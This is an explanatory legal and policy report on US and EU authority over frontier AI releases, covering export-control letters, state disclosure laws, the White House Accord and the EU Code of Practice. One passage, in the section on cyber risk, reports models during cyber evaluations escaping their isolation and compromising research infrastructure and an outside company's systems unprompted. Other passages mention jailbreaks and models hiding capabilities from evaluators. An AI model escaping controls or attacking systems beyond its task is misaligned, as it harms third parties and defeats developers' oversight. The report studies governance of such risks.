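Congress has been acting as though BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, but the bill has not become law. The bill doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. But the bill and BIS's earlier guidance together make the government's position the weaker one.

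### The rule of November 2026

BIS has since claimed some authority over remote access in a public rule. The interim rule, issued on 15 November, restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that current law supports every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed new authority.

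The rule concerns access to chips, so it doesn't settle whether a foreigner who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an export. It also removes the only control-list entry that covered model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration created that entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

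Commerce therefore has no standing public control specifying which models need an export licence. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could create one by setting technical criteria and placing models that meet them in a temporary category of the control list. Developers could then check a model against the criteria before launch. As of early December, BIS doesn't appear to have done this, and no second letter restricting an AI model has become public. Is-informed letters are confidential, so there could be another that only the company and the government know about.

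### Free speech

A longer ban would have raised First Amendment questions. Anthropic could have argued that Fable 5's answers are Anthropic's speech, and its US customers could have argued that they have a right to receive those answers. The government would have replied that it was controlling a tool that can break into computers, regardless of any opinions in the tool's answers.

Courts have considered a similar problem with encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do and the government's interest in national security. Under that approach, a narrow ban on giving foreigners working exploits would probably have a good chance of surviving. The June letter is harder to defend because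 it also blocked harmless uses, such as a foreign student in Boston asking Fable 5 about medieval history.

The Berman Amendment stops the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many US sanctions, to restrict "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, which sued over the letter, argued that the amendment covered Fable 5. But Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause, so the argument would have helped Legion only if the court found that IEEPA also applied.

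### What can a company do about a letter?

A company that receives an is-informed letter can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. BIS's rules also allow appeals against some administrative actions, but those appeals go to Kessler, whose superior signed the letter in this case.

Companies usually challenge federal agencies in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but it would struggle to get a judge to consider whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify the letter.

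Anthropic chose to negotiate. Legion, one of its customers, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

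Export cases often end this way because courts generally won't rule on a restriction that no longer exists. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal after the State Department abandoned its policy of refusing a company's applications for defence export licences. The government argued for dismissal on the same ground in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a long-running case about files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department had stopped regulating their export. Legion might have replied that Lutnick could reimpose the controls at any time. Even so, the government can use a letter for a few weeks, get the changes it wants and withdraw it before a judge decides whether it was legal.

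Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create such a process. Such a law would probably give the government firmer authority than it has now, because officials would no longer need to treat a chatbot's answer as an export.

### The order that disclaimed licensing

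Lutnick sent his letter ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The letter didn't breach the order, because the order's disclaimer of licensing covers only section 3 and doesn't affect export law.

Politically, the voluntary review and the export controls were harder to reconcile. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the administration for setting up a voluntary review and then bypassing it with the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The government's descriptions of its role also conflict. When the controls ended, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. A week later, a White House official said of OpenAI's new model that "no such permission is required or granted" and that developers alone decide when to release,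 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official's statement broadly matches the executive order, but not how the administration had just treated Anthropic.

### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

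The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Neither office administers export controls. Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. Two days later, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies.

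OpenAI's public description was milder. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it gave officials a list. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release, but objected to making them the long-term default because they kept the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI assessed the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as below its "critical" cyber threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

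CAISI then did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company launched the model publicly on 9 July.

### Formal orders and informal pressure

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement from the Commerce Secretary | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
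| Immediate effect | Anthropic cut off all customers | OpenAI limited access to about 20 companies |
| Penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None announced |
| Duration | 18 days of export controls | 13 days between preview and public launch |
| What a company could challenge in court | The letter | No formal decision |

The request did less damage, mainly because it came before anyone depended on the model. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 could not break Legion's product because Legion had never had access to the model. This is a good reason to raise concerns before launch, whatever legal form the intervention takes.

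The request was also harder to contest than a letter, which has to cite a law, so that a court can review whether the law allows it. OpenAI had no such legal basis to challenge, and a customer left off the list would have struggled to show that the government, rather than OpenAI, had excluded it. Officials did not have to explain why they accepted 20 companies but not a twenty-first.

The threat of a formal order probably made the request more effective. OpenAI agreed while Anthropic's public model was still offline, and *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) connects the two decisions. Kessler made the threat almost explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary process. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as influencing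 the framework that officials were still writing. Its decision is not evidence of how a developer would respond if it expected to win in court.

### Could other powers stop a release?

The government is a large customer and can refuse to buy a model or set conditions in its contracts. It can also put pressure on suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. These measures can cost a developer a lot of money, but they don't stop it from selling to everyone else.

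The Defense Production Act looks stronger, since it lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence and require companies to put government orders first. But its purpose is to obtain supplies. The president can use the allocation power to control general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. It would be difficult to call a model scarce, because a developer can serve the Pentagon and the public with the same one. The computing power that runs it could be scarce, and the government might claim priority access to it, which could slow a release. Using the act simply to keep a dangerous model off the market, however, would stretch it at least as far as the June letter stretched export law.

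Sanctions powers are broader than export controls in some respects, because they cover dealings with foreigners that aren't exports. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But they are subject to the Berman Amendment's protection for information, and they wouldn't restrict a release to Americans.

Export controls therefore remain the most practical legal tool, at least against a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it had never given anyone a copy. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, Commerce would have a clearer legal argument for acting before release, since people abroad would receive the technology itself. After publication, a letter to the developer would achieve very little because the developer couldn't recall the copies.

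## What must developers disclose to US authorities?

No federal law requires frontier developers in general to tell the government what their models can do to computer systems. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closest. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service describes the federal approach as relying largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with companies and powers that agencies already have. CAISI's agreements and the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 fit that description.

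California, New York and Illinois impose the disclosure duties that bind developers in general. A single company can have additional duties, as Anthropic does after promising the Commerce Department in June that it would report malicious activity.

### Whom the state laws cover

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the serious duties fall on large developers.

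Computing power is easy to calculate in advance, so a company knows before training whether a law will apply. But it is a poor measure of hacking ability, and a smaller model tuned to write exploits would fall outside all three laws. The NSA's classified threshold measures cyber capability directly. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions.

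Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states' laws apply to effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because people in those states can use its models. That may be legally correct, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no American office.

### California's SB 53

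The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the danger, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

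A developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

"Deploy" includes giving a model to outside partners to use. Anthropic would therefore have owed a report when it gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. Giving a model to CAISI for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

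Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The summaries give officials some information about models kept inside a company, which the federal review can miss. But the law gives the office no power to ask for a model.

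Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Staff who work on these risks can also report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company must not punish them for it.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers.

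### A narrow idea of cyber risk

All three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft, with no meaningful human supervision; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

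Helping a person is enough to trigger the weapons clause but not the cyber clause. If a criminal gang used a model to write exploits but directed the attack itself, the harm would apparently fall outside the cyber clause even if it cost $2 billion. The cyber clause is an odd fit for a model like Mythos Preview, which is dangerous largely because of what it would let a person do. A state could argue that someone who starts a model and leaves it working overnight, as Anthropic's engineers did, isn't really supervising it, but no court appears to have considered the question.

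The definition of an incident is even narrower, and covers theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to report it under that clause until someone was killed or injured as a result.

One incident shows how uncertain the duty to disclose is. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cyber evaluations, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. There is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion, so only one clause might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls,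 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was apparently measuring hacking rather than trying to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations may not excuse it from disclosing. But the clause may not apply at all, because breaking through a control does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

A company's own framework might commit it to more than the statute requires. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, so if the company has promised in that framework to test for offensive cyber capabilities, skipping the test could be a violation even if no incident occurred. The company can later weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

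### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. Both laws borrow heavily from California's but require developers to report incidents sooner.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
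| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
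| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and a developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The statement doesn't cover what a model can do, but the new office can write rules that add reporting requirements, so New York could require more information about cyber capability without passing another law.

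The public will learn little from the incident reports because all three states exempt them from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Federal officials may learn more, since California and Illinois can pass reports to the federal government and New York can share them with other government bodies.

### Who audits the developers?

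Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, a large developer hires an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes away.

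The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials automatically see only what the public sees. They can request the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exceptions could cover most of the important details of a cybersecurity finding.

Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether frontier AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate. An Illinois audit should help with claims about procedure, because it checks whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework. But a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the model or measure its capabilities.

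Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed California laws that build up the AI auditing profession. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As described there, the laws establish who may audit AI models but not whether developers must submit to an audit.

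On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to close that gap. Under them, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and it could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If the legislature agreed, this would be the first of these state laws to let a state stop a model, rather than only fine its developer for missing paperwork or a broken promise.

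### Can Washington override the states?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. The Trump administration prefers a federal standard, and Pozza, Scott and White see New York's law as in tension with that aim.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have obtained either against these three laws.

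SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three state laws also let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, but Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A voluntary federal review with no reporting duty would not meet these conditions.

### What investigators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into AI developers. It can get information that no disclosure law covers. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the commission can order a company to answer questions in writing, even if the commission doesn't suspect it of breaking the law. If the commission is investigating a possible violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. If a company objects, the commission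 must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. It is unclear which of these powers the FTC has used in the AI inquiry.

An FTC investigator could ask for internal test results, messages about a delayed launch, or the logs of an agent that broke out of its test environment. This is far more than a developer has to put in a transparency report. However, the FTC's powers are better suited to collecting records than to testing models, and it normally keeps what it collects confidential.

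The inquiry also gives some force to voluntary promises. If a developer falsely tells customers that outsiders have checked its safeguards, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, as it has long done with companies that broke their own privacy policies.

Congressional investigations usually begin with a letter, which a company may lawfully ignore. The committee can then issue a subpoena, and a company that defies it risks contempt proceedings, though these are slow. Unlike the FTC, a committee can generally publish what it receives. Publication helps public oversight but is a concern when the documents describe an unpatched flaw.

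### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's list of signatories does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have internal controls, a team and an outside auditor that each check whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees both. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.

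The accord creates no legal duty. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for the first steps, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
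| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. That could be useful if they help write the standards, but they can't begin by checking whether a company meets them.

The auditors send their reports to the board committee. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method. The accord's published terms do not entitle CAISI, the NSA, Congress or the public to read an audit. A company could choose to release one, and the FTC or a congressional committee could demand one. Otherwise, if an auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the directors of the company that built it would decide whether to tell anyone else.

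National Law Review makes a reasonable case for the general approach. Banks and public companies already use independent audits so that managers aren't the only judges of their own controls, and detailed technical rules for AI could quickly become obsolete. But banks also have government examiners who can read whatever they want, and the approach to AI has no equivalent.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

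Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the administration in May to screen frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before release. According to CNA, companies would have to pass the review to qualify for government contracts. CAISI would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. The requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

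The plan's main advantage is that the government can already choose what it buys, so officials wouldn't have to stretch export law as they did in June. Its main weakness is that a developer could give up federal contracts and release the model anyway, unless Congress gave the enforcement office stronger powers. CAISI would also need far more than $10 million a year.

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules, at least in general terms. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint published in June, warned that increasingly capable models raise concerns about cyber offence and other national security threats. The autumn sequel says governments should enact safety and security requirements and strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. It would also extend security duties to the companies that host models and the people who use them. Supporters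 can fairly say that attackers exploit weak systems as well as strong models. But funding a better public evaluator is a smaller step than making developers wait for its verdict.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points to the bipartisan Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that appeared around the same time as OpenAI's June blueprint. The Congressional Research Service says the draft would outline security testing for frontier models. A tougher Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar developers of the most advanced systems from releasing them without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

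Anthropic has written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

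This would give a developer the hearing that Anthropic didn't get in June. It would also set a very high standard, and on the public evidence Commerce probably couldn't have persuaded a judge that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 met it. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would give developers a single set of rules but take away some of the powers states have just acquired.

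Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants evaluators embedded inside companies, as in bank supervision. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, security executive Pankit Desai suspects that AI companies want barriers they can define themselves because cheaper Chinese models are hurting them. The suspicion is understandable, but Anthropic's bill would mainly burden the largest developers, including Anthropic. Desai's other objection is harder to answer. Rules that block models above a capability threshold need a reliable way to measure that capability, and he says Amodei concedes that the measures are still in development.

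*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes treating AI more like nuclear material. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face serious consequences. The paper also objects that legal protections written for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail.

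The case for a common scale is strong, because developers now write their own scales and outsiders can't easily compare them. The nuclear analogy is weaker, because regulators can sort a nuclear facility largely by the radioactive material it holds, while a model's score on a cyber test depends heavily on how evaluators run the test. Cyber tests also go out of date quickly, as UK AISI's Zero Energy range did. A hazard scale that took six months to write could need revising as soon as it was published, so Congress would do better to put the testing requirement in law and let an agency update the tests.

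## What does EU law require before a model is sold?

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a highly capable model to test it, reduce its dangers and report on both, but no government has to approve the model before it goes on sale. The company that puts a model on the EU market is called the model's "provider" in the Act. American and Chinese companies have the same duties as European ones if they offer a model in the EU, even for free.

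The Act states these duties briefly. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet them and contains most of the detail on cyberattacks.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

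The US state laws don't cover a smaller model that is unusually good at writing exploits. EU law partly closes this gap, because the Commission could designate such a model if it was general-purpose. A model that could only write exploits might not be general enough to count.

The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who drafted the Code's chapter on safety and security say in a statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability. A year later, the threshold had not changed. If it stays at 10²⁵, the AI Office will have to deal with many models that are far less capable at hacking than frontier models.

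Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test, or after the provider learns that it will. Companies can calculate training compute in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission must publish a list of the models in this category, leaving out trade secrets.

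IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer may therefore have to give the Commission early notice of a model that the Act never fully covers because the company decides not to release it.

The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, however. The term covers the first time a model becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or another product. It can include internal use if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview may well have counted if any Project Glasswing partner could use the model in the EU, since the definition states no exception for small groups of customers.

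People who modify someone else's model mostly don't have these duties. The Commission considers them providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model usually takes far less, so someone who published a version of Kimi K3 without its safeguards would probably have no duties to the AI Office under these rules.

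### From paperwork to testing

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Providers must keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers don't have to prepare the documentation for officials or other companies unless their model has systemic risk.

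Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers a model's ability to attack computer systems, which none of the duties above mentions. It requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: "cyber offence"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

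The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. A model can create this risk by making such attacks much easier for people who couldn't otherwise carry them out, or by making skilled attackers much more destructive. Unlike the cyber clause in the US state laws, this definition clearly covers a model that only writes exploits for human attackers.

### Signing the Code, or not

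The European Commission (2025) keeps a public list of signatories. It warned that some names might not appear there immediately.

The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign and follow it have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). But under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory could complete every step and still break the Act.

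A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It could send the Commission its own safety framework and test results and argue that they cover everything in Article 55. The Commission would then decide whether they do. Companies will have another option once the EU publishes harmonised technical standards for these models. A company that meets a standard will be legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers, a presumption the Code doesn't offer.

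### A new model under the Code

Suppose a signatory is training a model that it expects to be much better than its last one at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Code sets out roughly this timetable:

| Stage | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch | Approves its safety and security framework |
| Within five business days of approving it | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
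| During development | Runs quick tests at points set in advance, such as a given amount of training |
| Before launch | Completes a full risk assessment |
| By launch | Gives the AI Office a model report |
| After launch | Monitors the model and, if it is among the company's most capable, updates the report at least every six months |

The framework describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards it will add as its models improve. The company must also include an estimate of when it will next build a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing ones, so the AI Office should get some warning of large advances.

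For the full assessment, the company writes scenarios of how the model could cause harm. For example, a gang with little technical skill might use the model to shut down hospital networks. The company then works out each step the scenario would require, a process the Code calls risk modelling, and uses those steps to decide what to test. In this example, the gang would need access to the model, a way around its safeguards, a flaw in the hospitals' software and a route to the machines running that software.

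Under the Code, evaluators must work at least as hard to get results from the model as the attackers in the scenario would, for example by giving it similar tools and enough computing time. A company that tested with a small token budget would struggle to meet this standard if real attackers could use a larger one. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must try to stop the model from hiding what it can do. The Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the maximum of 30 days in the US executive order.

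The company uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs, or a label such as "moderate".

### How much risk is acceptable?

Under the Code, each company defines its own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, and explains why its way of using them keeps the risk acceptable. The Code itself sets no maximum level of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If "critical", the level GPT-6 Astra reached, is OpenAI's highest cyber tier, the Code would require OpenAI to add a higher one.

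The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, its safeguards may fail, or the model may improve after the assessment. But two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions, and each could plausibly claim to have followed the Code. This is the weakest part of the procedure for a government that wants to limit cyberattacks, because the company uses its own standard to justify its decision to the AI Office.

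If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it can't go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. It may have to delay, restrict or recall the model. It can add classifiers and train the model to refuse requests, but these safeguards have to be robust enough against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by further training. The Code also suggests giving the model to vetted users first, as Anthropic did through Glasswing.

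### Outside evaluators

A signatory must also have independent outside evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and they can't depend on the company financially or take its instructions about what to conclude. They don't have to work for a government, so Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing and still meet this requirement by using a qualified private evaluator.

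One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that already meets the Code's conditions for comparison. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. A model that is clearly better at hacking than existing models shouldn't qualify.

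The other exception applies if a company looks for a qualified evaluator early and can't appoint one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company can then release the model without outside evaluation, but has to treat this as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it found nobody, although it would have to justify this to the AI Office.

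After launch, the company must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. CAISI's unpublished agreements with US developers may contain similar terms.

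### The model report

The model report is the main document the AI Office gets about a particular model. It must explain in detail why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would have to change for the risk to become unacceptable. It includes all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describes how testers ran and scored each test. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. An official could therefore see whether the company is relying on the model's limited abilities or on its classifiers to keep the risk acceptable.

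The company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. For a cyber range, these could be records of complete attacks. Officials could use them to look for signs of cheating, or to check whether a model failed because it lacked skill or because a tool broke. The company must also attach reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

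The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where a national security law requires it. If the NSA ran its classified benchmark on an American model, the developer might have to leave out the result, and the EU would lack some of the best evidence on the model's cyber capability.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company can submit it up to 15 business days later if it promptly sends a shorter interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, so with the full extension, the complete report could have reached the AI Office as late as 30 June, the day the US export controls on the model ended.

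The public sees less because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies can also remove commercial secrets and details that would help attackers.

### Attacks with the model and attacks on the model

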